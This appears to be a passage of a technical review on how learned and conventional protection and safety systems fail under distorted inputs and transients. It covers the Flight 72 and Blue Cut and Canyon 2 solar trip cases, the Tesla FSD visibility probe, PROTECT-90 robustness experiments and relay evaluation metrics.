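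Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off any unit that showed the symptoms. It then removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check for oscillating readings. All of Qantas's A330s had the new software by November 2009. Airbus also reviewed the algorithms that processed other flight data. Some of these also had trouble with repeated spikes, but only when one of the three units was already out of use. The ATSB did not consider these weaknesses significant.

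The ATSB advises designers of new systems to assume that such units can produce patterns of false data that nobody has seen before. They should also consider different input values in every mode of operation, particularly during transitions between modes, according to the ATSB. This applies to any controller with memory. For example, a learned detector whose trip logic waits for several agreeing outputs can respond differently to the same window depending on the windows before it.

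### The Blue Cut fire

Unlike the Flight 72 failure, which required a rare equipment fault, the solar shutdowns required only an ordinary short circuit on a power line. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused 15 such faults on high-voltage lines. The fault at 11:45 lasted about 42 ms before the protection disconnected the line, as it should. Disconnecting the line did not cut off any solar plant, yet nearly 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped. The *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) explains why. It was published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grid.

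A solar plant's inverters turn direct current from the panels into alternating current synchronized with the grid. Each inverter stays synchronized using a phase-locked loop, a control that continuously tracks the phase of the grid's voltage. The speed at which the phase advances gives the frequency, which is normally 60 Hz in North America.

A short circuit between two conductors pulls their voltages towards each other and shifts their phase almost instantly. Measured over a short time $T$, a phase shift of $\Delta\theta$ degrees looks like a change in frequency of

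$$\Delta f = \frac{\Delta\theta}{360^\circ \times T}$$

If the phase slips back by 11° within 10 ms, this simple estimate gives about 57 Hz although the grid is still at 60 Hz. Measured over a full second, the same slip would lower the estimate by only 0.03 Hz. A real phase-locked loop smooths its estimate, so these figures are only illustrative, but every near-instantaneous estimate has this weakness.

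The inverters were set to trip within 10 ms if the frequency fell to 57 Hz or below. Ten milliseconds is less than one cycle, so the inverters could act on the false reading before the voltage had settled. The lowest true frequency on the western grid that day was 59.867 Hz.

This error accounts for only part of the loss. NERC separates three causes:

| What the inverters did | Approximate loss | What they had measured |
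|---|---|---|
| Tripped on low frequency | 700 MW | A false frequency |
| Paused their output because of low voltage | 450 MW | A real drop in voltage |
| Tripped on excessive direct current after pausing | 100 MW | Unknown; the manufacturers were still investigating |

The estimates add up to slightly more than the recorded total, which comes from readings taken about every four seconds. A better frequency estimate would not have prevented the second loss, because the voltage really was low and most installed inverters were set to pause below 90% of normal voltage. This setting may be the greater danger in the longer term. NERC's simulations suggested that a single transmission fault could expose about 7,200 MW of inverters to voltages that low.

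### What certification covered, and how engineers found the cause

The US electrical code required solar developers to install inverters certified under the UL 1741 standard. Its tests drew heavily on a 2003 standard for generators of less than 10 MW on local distribution networks. A main concern of the 2003 standard was islanding, in which a generator keeps supplying a section of network that has been cut off from the rest. Quick disconnection guards against this, but a large plant on the transmission grid should stay connected through a brief fault. NERC found that the two sets of requirements conflicted, so a certified inverter would not necessarily ride through a transmission fault.

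The 10 ms setting also came from the wording of a NERC standard, which listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 Hz or below in the western grid. Many manufacturers read this as a requirement to trip, but NERC regards it as permission to trip where the equipment needs protecting.

After the event, the inverter manufacturers took recordings of the voltage waveform from substations that had captured the fault and played them into their inverters. One model indicated a frequency much lower than the real one and very close to the 57 Hz trip setting. The manufacturers could have run the same test with recordings of earlier faults before the inverters went into service, but a single recording might not have been enough to reveal the problem. All 15 faults on the day of the fire had roughly the same size and duration, but only four led to a loss of solar generation. The phase jump is larger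 when the fault is between two conductors, as it was at 11:45, and smaller further from the fault.

The local utility and the grid operator listed eleven faults between August 2016 and May 2017 that made solar plants disconnect, each causing a loss of 30 to 1,178 MW. The list does not separate false frequency readings from other causes. According to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018), engineers collected data from 26 solar developments with inverters from ten manufacturers and traced the frequency error to one manufacturer's inverters. The error was enough to cause a loss of 700 MW because inverters with the same software and settings can misread the frequency in the same way at the same moment.

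The manufacturer added a delay, so an inverter now trips only after the frequency has stayed too low for five seconds or too high for two. This makes false trips less likely, but the inverters would also wait five seconds to disconnect if the frequency really fell below 57 Hz.

### The Canyon 2 fire

On 9 October 2017, another California wildfire, Canyon 2, caused two faults just over two minutes apart. Solar output fell by 682 MW after the first and by 937 MW after the second. *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018), by NERC and the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, found that no inverter had tripped on frequency this time. By then, the manufacturer had corrected over 97% of its transmission-connected solar inverters in the area of California's main grid operator. Both faults were between two conductors, the type that causes the larger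 phase jumps, so the absence of frequency trips is good evidence that the delay worked.

Most of the inverters that tripped did so because of overvoltage. The grid standard's voltage limits allow an inverter to trip without delay at 1.2 times normal voltage. These limits refer to the root-mean-square (RMS) voltage, a kind of average over the waveform, and conventional digital relays filter the voltage before comparing it with the limits. Some manufacturers had instead programmed their inverters to compare raw samples, taken thousands of times a second, with the same limits. In one recording from the event, the voltage exceeded 1.2 times its normal peak for 1.33 ms, or 0.08 of a cycle.

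A spike that short barely affects an RMS value. If the voltage stays at 1.4 times its normal peak for 1.33 ms near the crest of an otherwise normal cycle, the RMS voltage over that cycle rises by less than 8%. The curve does not allow a trip until the voltage is 10% too high, and then only after a second. But an inverter that compares raw samples with the 1.2 limit trips immediately.

Here, unlike in the Blue Cut fire, the reading could be accurate. The error was applying a limit meant for a filtered value to an unfiltered one. NERC and WECC also point out that some of these trips could not have protected the inverter, because its circuit breaker takes two or three cycles to open and the spike is over well before then. They recommend filtering the voltage before comparing it with the curve, and setting any separate limit for brief spikes much higher, based on what the equipment can withstand.

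Overvoltage had already tripped inverters before 2017, and NERC lists it among the causes that plants reported after the Blue Cut fire. The correction for false frequency readings did not address it, and many inverters also still paused at low voltage. Other plants lost output because the phase-locked loop briefly lost track of the grid's voltage and the inverter shut down. At some, current flowed backwards into the direct-current side, which one manufacturer's software classed as a major fault. Those inverters stayed off for an average of 81 minutes because someone had to reset them by hand.

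The source of the voltage spikes remained uncertain, but NERC and WECC suspected that the plants had helped to cause them. During a fault, the inverters paused while the plants' capacitors, which support voltage, stayed connected. When the fault cleared, the voltage inside the plants may have overshot before the inverters resumed. Voltages were much higher at the inverters' terminals than at the plants' connections to the grid. If this explanation is right, testers could miss the defect by replaying a substation recording into an inverter, as they had done to expose the frequency error, because the recording would not contain the spike. NERC and WECC called for detailed simulations of the plants.

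### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software steers, accelerates and brakes a car under the driver's supervision, using learned models to interpret camera images. Glare, fog and airborne dust can degrade those images, so the software includes a degradation detection system meant to detect when visibility is too poor and warn the driver. According to Carscoops' *Feds Expand Tesla FSD Investigation After Visibility Failures*, Tesla introduced this system after mid-2021, when it dropped radar and other sensors in favour of cameras.

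The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of this system in October 2024 after identifying four crashes in reduced visibility, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall, on 18 March 2026, according to Tesla North's *NHTSA Probes Tesla FSD Performance in Glare and Low Visibility* (2026). The document opening that analysis (NHTSA, 2026) describes the problem as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. It lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles have the software. The preliminary evaluation had covered about 2.4 million, according to NHTSA.

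Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, after a report of a fatal crash the previous November. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. If that estimate holds, the update would leave most of the known failures unfixed, much as correcting the frequency trips in solar inverters left the inverters vulnerable to overvoltage.

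NHTSA was still investigating on 2 July 2026, when it sent Tesla a request for more information. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) refers to a "potential failure" to alert the driver in time, so the defect remains an allegation. Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes would also require the distance that drivers covered in poor visibility with the software switched on. The alleged fault is in the system that should detect distorted images, not necessarily in the learned models that use them to drive.

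## Does a good score on clean inputs predict performance on distorted ones?

Experiments on simulated grids suggest that a good score on clean inputs only partly predicts performance on distorted ones. In the most direct experiment, which compared two learned models, the one with the better clean score also did better in ten of eleven comparisons on distorted inputs. But the clean scores did not predict how much each model's performance would drop, and under the harshest distortion, the model that had been better at locating faults on clean inputs did worse than the other.

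That experiment was a replay test, in which the tester feeds the model fixed inputs, so the model's outputs do not affect later inputs as they would in a driving or robot test with feedback.

### Two models trained on clean data

Oelhaf and colleagues ran the experiment on the benchmark of 9,022 simulated faults described earlier. These faults come from *PROTECT-90* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) and share one 90 kV grid layout, with randomly varied operating points, line parameters and fault conditions. In the classification task, the models identified the type of any fault that began within a 20 ms window, meaning which conductors it involved and whether it reached earth. In the localization task, they estimated the fault's position as a percentage of the line's length.

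One model was a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, with 100 internal units. Each unit computed a weighted sum of all 6,144 inputs and returned that sum, or zero if it was negative. The model's answer was a weighted sum of those 100 results. Training adjusted more than 600,000 weights.

The other model used boosted decision trees. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of comparisons, such as whether a particular current sample exceeds a threshold. Boosting adds trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the previous ones. Oelhaf and colleagues used 100 boosting rounds.

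They trained both models on clean windows, calculated the scaling constants from clean data too, and then distorted only the test windows. With five-fold cross-validation, every fault served as test data once. They repeated each random distortion five times and averaged the results. The distortions were:

- Random noise at signal-to-noise ratios of 20 and 10 decibels, which correspond to noise of about 10% and 32% of each channel's own signal.
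- Clipping of the currents at 50% or 30% of their clean peak, a crude stand-in for saturation.
- Timing jitter, which shifted each relay's channels by a separate whole number of samples, at levels of two and four samples. Four samples last about 0.6 ms, or 11 degrees of a 50 Hz cycle.

| Test inputs | Location error, network | Location error, trees | Fault-type score, network | Fault-type score, trees |
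|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.20% | 14.78% | 0.991 | 0.745 |
| Noise, 20 dB | 10.48% | 14.91% | 0.989 | 0.592 |
| Noise, 10 dB | 12.55% | 15.75% | 0.982 | 0.274 |
| Clipping at 50% | 15.91% | 17.44% | 0.982 | 0.682 |
| Clipping at 30% | 24.36% | 20.56% | 0.959 | 0.534 |
| Jitter, 2 samples | 12.30% | 15.05% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Jitter, 4 samples | 15.06% | 15.28% | 0.983 | 0.682 |

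The location errors are averages, as a share of line length, and the fault-type score is macro-F1, on which 1 is perfect.

The network was clearly better than the trees at locating faults on clean inputs, but it lost more accuracy under every distortion. Under the harshest clipping, its error grew by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.4 for the trees. On a 100 km line, that is an increase in average error from about 10 km to about 24 km. If faults are spread evenly along the line, always guessing the midpoint would give an average error of 25 km, so the network's estimates under this clipping were barely better than that guess.

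The order of the averages reversed only at that level. With four samples of jitter, the two models had nearly equal average errors, but the network's error varied much more between folds, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points compared with 0.31 for the trees. A spread that wide means the network did worse than the trees in at least one of the five folds.

In classification, the network kept its lead over the trees throughout. Its score never fell below 0.959, while moderate noise lowered the trees' score from 0.745 to 0.592 and stronger noise lowered it to 0.274. The network was therefore less robust than the trees at locating faults but much more robust at classifying them. An engineer could not have predicted either result from the clean scores, or have called one type of model "robust" after testing it on only one task.

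The boosted trees classified poorly partly because of their settings. When Oelhaf and colleagues changed only the minimum number of training examples in each final branch, the clean score rose from 0.745 to 0.967. They did not report the improved version's score on noisy inputs, so the drop to 0.274 was measured only on the weaker configuration and may not be typical of boosted trees.

### Why the damage differed

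A plausible explanation is how each model combines its inputs, although the experiment did not test this. Independent noise pushes some samples up and others down, so much of it cancels in a weighted sum over thousands of inputs. A tree compares one sample at a time with a threshold, so noise on that sample can send the decision down the wrong branch.

Clipping moves the large currents in the same direction, towards zero, so the errors do not cancel in the network's sums. A tree's comparison may still give the same result, because a current clipped from 25 A to 12 A is still above a threshold of 8 A. The trees' location estimates also cannot be as far off, because they combine values fitted to real positions during training, whereas a weighted sum has no such limit.

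How much clipping hurts a model also depends on the task. Classifying a fault depends mainly on which conductors' currents changed. If the peak current rises fivefold when the fault begins, clipping at 30% of the new peak makes the rise look like only 50%, but it still appears on the right conductors. Estimating the distance to the fault, however, requires the size of the current relative to the voltage, and clipping removes that information.

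Unfamiliar faults with clean measurements reduced the network's performance less than the harshest clipping did. Oelhaf and colleagues also trained the models on faults from the lower 80% of the electrical resistance range and tested them on the top 20%, then did the reverse. The network's location error was 10.33% in the first test and 12.34% in the second, and its fault-type score stayed above 0.97. These were modest changes in resistance, since the whole range only went up to 10 ohms. Still, someone who tested the network only on new faults with perfect measurements would have concluded that it handled new conditions well.

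### Missing channels, slower sampling and gaps

Two earlier studies looked at lost data instead of inaccurate data. In *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2025) used faults from the same simulated grid, with longer windows of 50 ms and a tuned network with two internal layers. They removed channels, lowered the sampling rate or replaced a stretch of every channel with zeros.

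| Data lost | Fault-type score | Location error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 7.8% |
| All voltages | About 0.990 | 13.4% |
| All currents | About 0.990 | 20.6% |
| One of the three phases | 0.85 to 0.87 | About 9.8% |
| Sampling at 800 Hz instead of 6,400 Hz | 0.990 | 7.70% |
| Sampling at 400 Hz | 0.985 | 8.20% |
| Sampling at 100 Hz | 0.894 | 14.67% |
| A gap of 5 to 20 ms | 0.986 to 0.990 | 7.48 to 7.66% |

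Many of these losses had almost no effect. Removing every current sensor did not change the fault-type score, because the voltages also show which conductors a fault involves. Removing one phase took away fewer channels but lowered that score far more, because a fault between phases A and B can resemble a fault from B to earth when no sensor measures A.

Slower sampling also had surprisingly little effect until the rate was extremely low. At 100 Hz the converter takes only two samples per cycle, and both can land where the wave crosses zero. The fault-type score was still 0.894 at that rate, perhaps because the three phases are normally a third of a cycle apart and so do not all cross zero together.

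The short gaps appeared to improve localization slightly, but Oelhaf and colleagues attributed this to random variation. Even a 40 ms gap raised the error to only 8.08%. These results depend on the window's length, since a 20 ms gap leaves 30 ms of data in a 50 ms window but could erase all of a 20 ms window.

Losing a single relay's data never changed the fault-type score by more than 0.5%. For localization, the effect depended on which relay was missing. The middle substation, where all four lines meet, has four of the eight relays. Removing any one of these barely affected the localization error, but removing all four raised it from 7.8% to 15.9%. The remaining relays could evidently make up for one missing neighbour but not for all four. Testing each relay's failure separately would therefore have underestimated the effect of losing the whole substation.

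Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Data Sparsity on Machine Learning for Fault Detection*, had already found a similar contrast between tasks. After they lowered the sampling rate by a factor of fifty, their model still detected faults with an F1-score of 0.999. Its score for identifying the faulted line fell by 55.61% without the current measurements and by 9.73% without the middle substation.

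A separate group, Abukhousa, Qwbaiban and colleagues (2026), obtained a comparable result and traced its cause in *One-Cycle Fault Classification and Faulted-Line Identification on the PROTECT-90 Dataset*. They trained networks to identify which of the four lines had the fault, using the first 20 ms after it began. With all 48 channels, their main network identified the correct line for all 1,230 test faults. It did the same with only the 24 current channels, but its accuracy dropped to 53.09% with only the 24 voltage channels. A second network with a different internal design reached 50.57% on the voltage channels, so the design did not cause the drop.

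The grid's layout explains why both figures are close to a half. The four lines form two pairs, and the lines in each pair run in parallel between the same two substations. Voltage sensors at those substations give nearly the same readings whichever of the two lines is faulty. A network could identify the right pair but not the faulty line within it. If it always picked the same line from each pair, its accuracy would be about 50% and its macro-F1 about 0.33. Abukhousa and colleagues report macro-F1 scores of 0.37 and 0.30 for the two networks.

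Here too, the number of missing channels poorly predicts the loss of accuracy. A random selection of 24 channels, the same number as in the voltage-only test but including some that measured currents, gave an accuracy of 99.02%.

### Retraining a model and only testing it

These experiments measure different things depending on whether the researchers trained a new model on the degraded data. Suppose a controller estimates a current by averaging two sensors that both read 100 A. If one sensor fails and reads zero, the existing controller gives 50 A, half the true value. A new controller trained with only the working sensor gives 100 A. The working sensor still provided enough information, but the existing controller depended on both sensors.

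Let $f_c$ be the model trained on clean data and $f_d$ the same type of model trained on distorted data. Let $E_c$ and $E_d$ be a model's error on clean and distorted test inputs. The loss in a test without retraining then has two parts:

$$E_d(f_c) - E_c(f_c) = \big[E_d(f_d) - E_c(f_c)\big] + \big[E_d(f_c) - E_d(f_d)\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss that remains after retraining. It estimates how much useful information the distortion removed, although a better type of model might extract more from what is left. The second bracket is the original model's brittleness, the part of its loss that retraining for the distortion would have avoided.

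| Experiment | Trained on degraded data? | How the papers settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, clipping and jitter (2026) | No | Oelhaf and colleagues state that they trained on clean data and distorted only the test data |
| Channel subsets (2026) | Yes, by implication | Abukhousa and colleagues sized the network's input to the channels available |
| Missing data and fault location (2025) | Probably, at least for slower sampling | No explicit statement, but the number of inputs changes |
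| Missing data and fault detection (2025) | Unclear | No explicit statement |

The 2025 study of fault location describes a baseline model trained on the complete data and then compares performance under each type of loss. The researchers could have retrained the model for each type or tested it unchanged. The sampling results suggest retraining. A 50 ms window holds 15,360 numbers at 6,400 Hz but only 240 at 100 Hz, and a network built for the larger input cannot accept the smaller one unless something fills in the missing values. The error also fell slightly, from 7.80% to 7.49%, when the researchers halved the sampling rate, which would be odd for an unchanged network with worse data. Gaps leave the input the same size, and the results for them don't indicate which method the researchers used.

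An engineer choosing equipment can use the retrained results directly. If the relays will only sample at 800 Hz, a model trained at 800 Hz could probably locate these faults about as well as one trained at 6,400 Hz. But the results do not show that a model trained at 6,400 Hz would work in an 800 Hz relay. Similarly, results for a model designed without current inputs do not show how a model that relies on them would perform if they failed during a fault. Abukhousa and colleagues make the same distinction and say that they did not inject missing data or noise during operation.

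None of the four papers reports both figures for the same distortion, so the exact split between lost information and brittleness is unknown. The noise and clipping results put some limits on it, because both models received distorted versions of the same faults. With noise at 10 dB, the trees scored 0.274 at naming the fault type while the network scored 0.982, so the noisy inputs must have contained nearly all the information needed for the task, and the trees failed to use it. At the harshest clipping, the trees located faults with an error of 20.56% and the network with an error of 24.36%, so at least 3.8 percentage points of the network's error came from how it used its inputs.

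Another comparison suggests that the network was more brittle than it appeared. Oelhaf and colleagues also built a new network that took only the six channels of a single relay as input, and its average location error was 22.22%. The original network did worse than this when its currents were clipped, even though it still had undistorted voltages from all eight relays.

The losses in the SysNoise study of image models also combine missing information with brittleness, because the researchers did not retrain the models. Pictures look much the same to people after changes in resizing, so most of the loss from those changes is probably brittleness.

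### How far the grid results reach

All four grid papers use simulated faults, and the three whose layout is known use the same double-line grid. Their agreement makes a programming mistake less likely but gives little evidence about other grids. In a meshed network, where current can reach a fault by many routes, Oelhaf and colleagues expect that fault types could be harder to tell apart, but that the extra paths could help locate faults.

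The distortion experiment also compared only two types of model, too few to calculate a correlation between clean and distorted performance, and the near-perfect clean scores leave little room for ranking. A third model, a convolutional network that detects short patterns in the waveform, beat both on clean data, with a fault-type score of 0.999 and a location error of 9.65%. Oelhaf and colleagues did not test it on distorted inputs, so its classification lead of 0.008 over the simpler network is almost no evidence of which of the two would be safer with a noisy sensor.

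They also applied each distortion separately, so the effect of several at once is unknown. The combined loss could be smaller than the sum of the separate losses if two distortions damage the same information, or larger if each removes what the model needs to compensate for the other. The results for the middle substation show that the second case can occur with missing data. The scores are averages over windows and do not count wrong trips. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* counts them for clean data from the same simulation.

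For a utility, the most important missing comparison is between learned and conventional methods on distorted inputs. On clean data, a conventional formula that uses synchronised measurements from both ends of the line located faults more accurately than every learned model. Its error was 5.42% when it used the same windows as the network and 2.74% when it could wait for the current to settle. The comparison favoured the formula, since Oelhaf and colleagues gave it the true line parameters, the faulted line and the fault type, none of which the learned models received. The formula should also become less accurate when the currents are clipped or badly synchronised, but they tested it only on clean data. The network's error rose from 10.20% to 24.36% with clipping, so clipping can make a good learned locator much less accurate, but we don't know whether the formula would have done any better.

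## Which measures reveal failures around a transient?

Most recordings contain only a few milliseconds in which a fault begins or ends, so a score averaged over all windows gives those moments little weight. Such a score can hide a detector's failures even on a test set full of transients. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* shows how large this effect can be by scoring four fault detectors in several ways on the same clean simulated faults from PROTECT-90.

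### Five periods around a fault

Each detector examines a 20 ms window every 2.5 ms and decides whether a fault is present. The researchers date the decision to the end of the window, because a relay could not act on it any earlier, and sort the windows into five groups:

| Group | When the window ends | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Deep pre-fault | At least 40 ms before the fault begins | No trip |
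| Near pre-fault | Less than 40 ms before the fault begins | No trip |
| Fault onset | First window to end at or after the start of the fault | Trip |
| Developed fault | Later windows, until the fault ends | Trip |
| Post-clearing | At least 20 ms after the fault ends | No trip |

An onset window contains at most 2.5 ms of the fault, so a detector that misses the fault there can still trip on the next window. The post-clearing group excludes windows that end less than 20 ms after the fault clears, because they still contain part of the fault. The leftover transients mentioned earlier are therefore a likely cause of false trips in this group.

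Three of the detectors are learned. Boosted trees and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, both use 304 features, including each channel's largest jump between neighbouring samples and its share of energy at 400 Hz and above. A convolutional network uses the raw samples. The fourth detector is a simple reference that uses one-cycle phasors to measure the imbalance between the three phase currents. A balanced three-phase fault produces almost no lasting imbalance, and the reference missed 98.57% of the windows in such faults, so its results are weak evidence of how a complete conventional relay would perform.

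A detector trips when its score exceeds a threshold, which sets its balance between dependability and security. To compare the detectors fairly, the researchers limited false trips for each one to 0.1% of the non-fault windows in a separate validation set. Within that limit, they chose the threshold that missed the fewest developed-fault windows. On the test faults, the average false-trip rates were between 0.078% and 0.092%, although 17 of the 60 individual runs exceeded the limit, with rates up to 1.9 times the limit.

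| Measure | Boosted trees | Convolutional network | Logistic regression | Imbalance reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.99999 | 0.99970 | 0.99931 | 0.96966 |
| Developed-fault windows missed | 0.007% | 0.008% | 1.99% | 38.29% |
| Onset windows missed | 2.11% | 10.83% | 29.32% | 99.97% |
| False trips per post-clearing window | 0.138% | 0.122% | 0.164% | 0.161% |
| Episodes with a false trip after clearing | 11.3% | 12.7% | 16.8% | 19.1% |
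| Episodes without a trip within 40 ms | 0% | 0% | 0.23% | 25.5% |
| Median delay | 1.31 ms | 1.49 ms | 1.84 ms | 10.19 ms |
| 95th-percentile delay | 2.43 ms | 3.00 ms | 14.03 ms | 20.68 ms |

An episode is one simulated second with one fault in it.

### What the area under the curve hides

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots, for each threshold, the share of fault windows a detector catches against the share of non-fault windows in which it trips. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen fault window scores higher than a randomly chosen non-fault window. A perfect detector has an area of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

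All three learned detectors have areas under the curve above 0.999, and these differ by less than 0.0007. Yet with the 0.1% budget, logistic regression misses about 280 times as many developed-fault windows as the boosted trees.

The area barely reflects this difference because the budget covers only the leftmost thousandth of the curve. A detector that caught no faults until its false-trip rate reached 0.1%, and every fault beyond that point, would have an area of 0.999 but be useless within the budget. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes the same problem in detecting network intrusions, where only false-alarm rates up to 0.01% are usable, and suggests measuring the area over that range alone.

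Some researchers switch to the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of faults caught. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area under this curve is not generally a better measure when one class is rare. For a relay, fixing the false-trip rate and reporting the missed faults is more direct.

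The ranking still depends on the budget. The boosted trees and the convolutional network are almost tied at 0.1%. At 0.01%, the trees miss 0.195% of developed-fault windows and the network misses only 0.039%. At 0.001%, the network does worse, missing 3.128% while the trees miss 1.575%. This comparison is unreliable, though, because each threshold depends on at most three false trips in the validation data.

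Balanced accuracy averages the shares of fault and non-fault windows that a detector classifies correctly, so a high score can also hide failures. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2026), a benchmark covering four simulated grids, reports balanced accuracies of about 0.83 to 0.95 for its selected learned fault detectors, but on two of the grids those detectors missed about 19 to 26% of fault windows. Some of these misses may matter little, because the benchmark counts a 50 ms window as a fault window even if only a few milliseconds of it overlap the fault.

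When Oelhaf and colleagues changed the operating and fault conditions, the balanced accuracy of some detectors fell to about 0.50, the score expected from random guessing. These detectors were reporting a fault in nearly every window. A detector that never reported a fault would also have scored 0.50, but the two failures would affect a utility very differently.

### One false window can open a breaker

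A false-trip rate of 0.138% per window sounds small, but a relay that acts on a single output needs only one false window to disconnect a line. If each of $n$ windows has an independent chance $p$ of a false trip, the chance of at least one in an episode is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The figures in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* allow an estimate of $n$. Each detector made 10.4 million predictions in three passes through the 9,022 episodes, or about 384 per episode in each pass. The size of the validation set and the false-trip rates for each period imply that about 163 of these came after clearing, so $n$ is about 163. With $p$ at 0.138%, the formula predicts a false trip in 20% of episodes, but the boosted trees had one in only 11.3%.

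The observed figure is lower because the errors cluster. The trees averaged 0.22 false windows per episode (163 × 0.00138), but these all fell in 11.3% of the episodes, so each affected episode had about two. Neighbouring windows share seven-eighths of their samples, so a transient that causes one false window is likely to cause another 2.5 ms later.

Clustering can also change which detector looks better. The convolutional network had fewer false windows after clearing than the trees did, but more of its episodes had at least one false window. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

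The trees' errors cluster far more before the fault. Their false-trip rates were 0.006% in deep pre-fault windows and 0.011% in near pre-fault windows. If the errors were independent, almost 0.9% of episodes would contain a false trip at these rates, but only 0.011% did, or about one episode in 9,022. That episode must have contained roughly 80 false windows, so the detector reported a fault during much of a healthy period.

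These two patterns need different remedies. Requiring three agreeing outputs in a row would probably remove many of the brief false trips after clearing, but it would add a 5 ms delay and would not stop a false signal that lasts for 80 windows. The researchers suggest testing this kind of logic but did not test it.

A stricter threshold also reduces false trips after clearing, but it increases missed faults. For the convolutional network, reducing the budget from 0.1% to 0.01% lowered the share of episodes with a false trip after clearing from 12.7% to 2.1% and raised the share of developed-fault windows it missed from 0.008% to 0.039%. For logistic regression, the same change raised the share of missed windows from 1.99% to 16.13%.

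The budget depends on how much quiet signal the tester includes, because it pools the periods before and after the fault. If every episode began with one more second of steady current, the trees' pooled false-trip rate would fall from 0.079% to about 0.037%, even though the detector would handle transients no better. This assumes the same error rate in the added windows.

The rate of missed trips can be higher per window than per episode. Logistic regression missed 1.99% of developed-fault windows but failed to trip within 40 ms in 0.23% of episodes, because a relay that acts on the first output needs only one correct window. If the relay waits for several agreeing outputs, gaps in the trip signal matter more. Logistic regression stopped signalling while the fault was still active in 11.1% of episodes, compared with 0.31% for the trees and 0.17% for the convolutional network. The longest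 gap in each logistic regression run averaged 475 ms.

### False trips per hour

Researchers who detect epileptic seizures from brain recordings face the same choice between windows and events. *SzCORE* (2024), a framework for testing such detectors, notes that a clinician cannot learn from sample-by-sample scores how many seizures the detector missed or how many false alarms it raised. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (2025) therefore scored 28 algorithms by event. The top-scoring algorithm detected 37% of seizures and raised 1.34 false alarms a day, while others in the top five raised as many as 14 a day. A hospital can use these daily counts, but not a percentage of windows, to judge whether the false alarms would be tolerable.

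A relay has to run for years, so its evaluation also needs a false-trip rate per unit of time, but the grid data contain too little normal operation to provide one. The pre-fault parts of all 9,022 episodes total only about 50 minutes, during which the imbalance reference had no false trips. If false trips happen at random, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3.6 per hour.

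*The Price of a Cycle* (2026), which compares phasors with raw samples as inputs to learned fault classifiers, reports a false-fault rate of 0.208% for its best configuration and takes this to confirm that false indications are not frequent. The PROTECT-90 detectors make 400 decisions a second. At that pace, a rate of 0.208% per decision would mean an average of nearly one false output every second. The number of separate false trips would depend on how the errors clustered.

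### The first trip decides

Some learned controllers choose which line to disconnect as well as whether to trip. Oelhaf, Luce and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Distribution-Grid Protection*, trained one for a simulated medium-voltage grid with 15 line segments. At each sample, 9,600 times a second, the controller either waits or trips one segment. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a controller using rewards for its actions. The training was offline, meaning it used a fixed set of recordings, so a trip did not change what came next.

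The researchers scored every time step, as if the controller could keep correcting itself, and then scored only the first trip in each episode. They tested it on 214 episodes with a fault and 11 with harmless switching or other disturbances. Four of the versions they trained show how far the two scores can disagree:

| Version | F1 per step | False trips per step | Correct first trips in 214 faults | False trips in 11 non-fault episodes |
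|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.9637 | 2.05% | 210 | 8 |
| Stronger penalty on unfamiliar actions | 0.9738 | 0.28% | 197 | 6 |
| Weaker penalty on unfamiliar actions | 0.9023 | 0.76% | 200 | 4 |
| More weight on future rewards | 0.9701 | 0.10% | 211 | 6 |

The default version tripped the correct line first in 98.13% of the faults but tripped falsely in 8 of the 11 non-fault episodes (73%). The 95% confidence interval for the false-trip rate is wide, from 43% to 90%, but even 43% is far too high for a relay. The interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each version only once.

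The version with the best per-step score, an F1 of 0.9738, tripped the correct line first in only 197 faults and the wrong line first in 15. The default version tripped the wrong line first only once. Per-step scores can hide this failure because an early mistake is only one error among many correct steps. A controller that picks the wrong line for one step and the right line for the next 999 is correct 99.9% of the time, even though it has already disconnected a healthy line.

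Giving more weight to future rewards cut false trips per step to a twentieth of the default rate, but the number of non-fault episodes with a false trip fell only from eight to six. The version with the fewest such episodes, four, also failed to trip in 13 of the 214 faults, so it may just have been less likely to trip in general.

Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of episodes. Because 214 of the 225 test episodes contain a fault, the default version handles 95% of all episodes correctly. On a grid with ten harmless disturbances for every fault, the same controller would make about seven false trips per fault.

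### A penalty that training never applied

Oelhaf and colleagues trained three versions of their controller, with penalties of 10, 100 and 200 points for tripping when there is no fault, and all three made identical predictions. The 100-point penalty appears to discourage false trips strongly, since a correct trip earns only 5 points, as does waiting through a harmless event.

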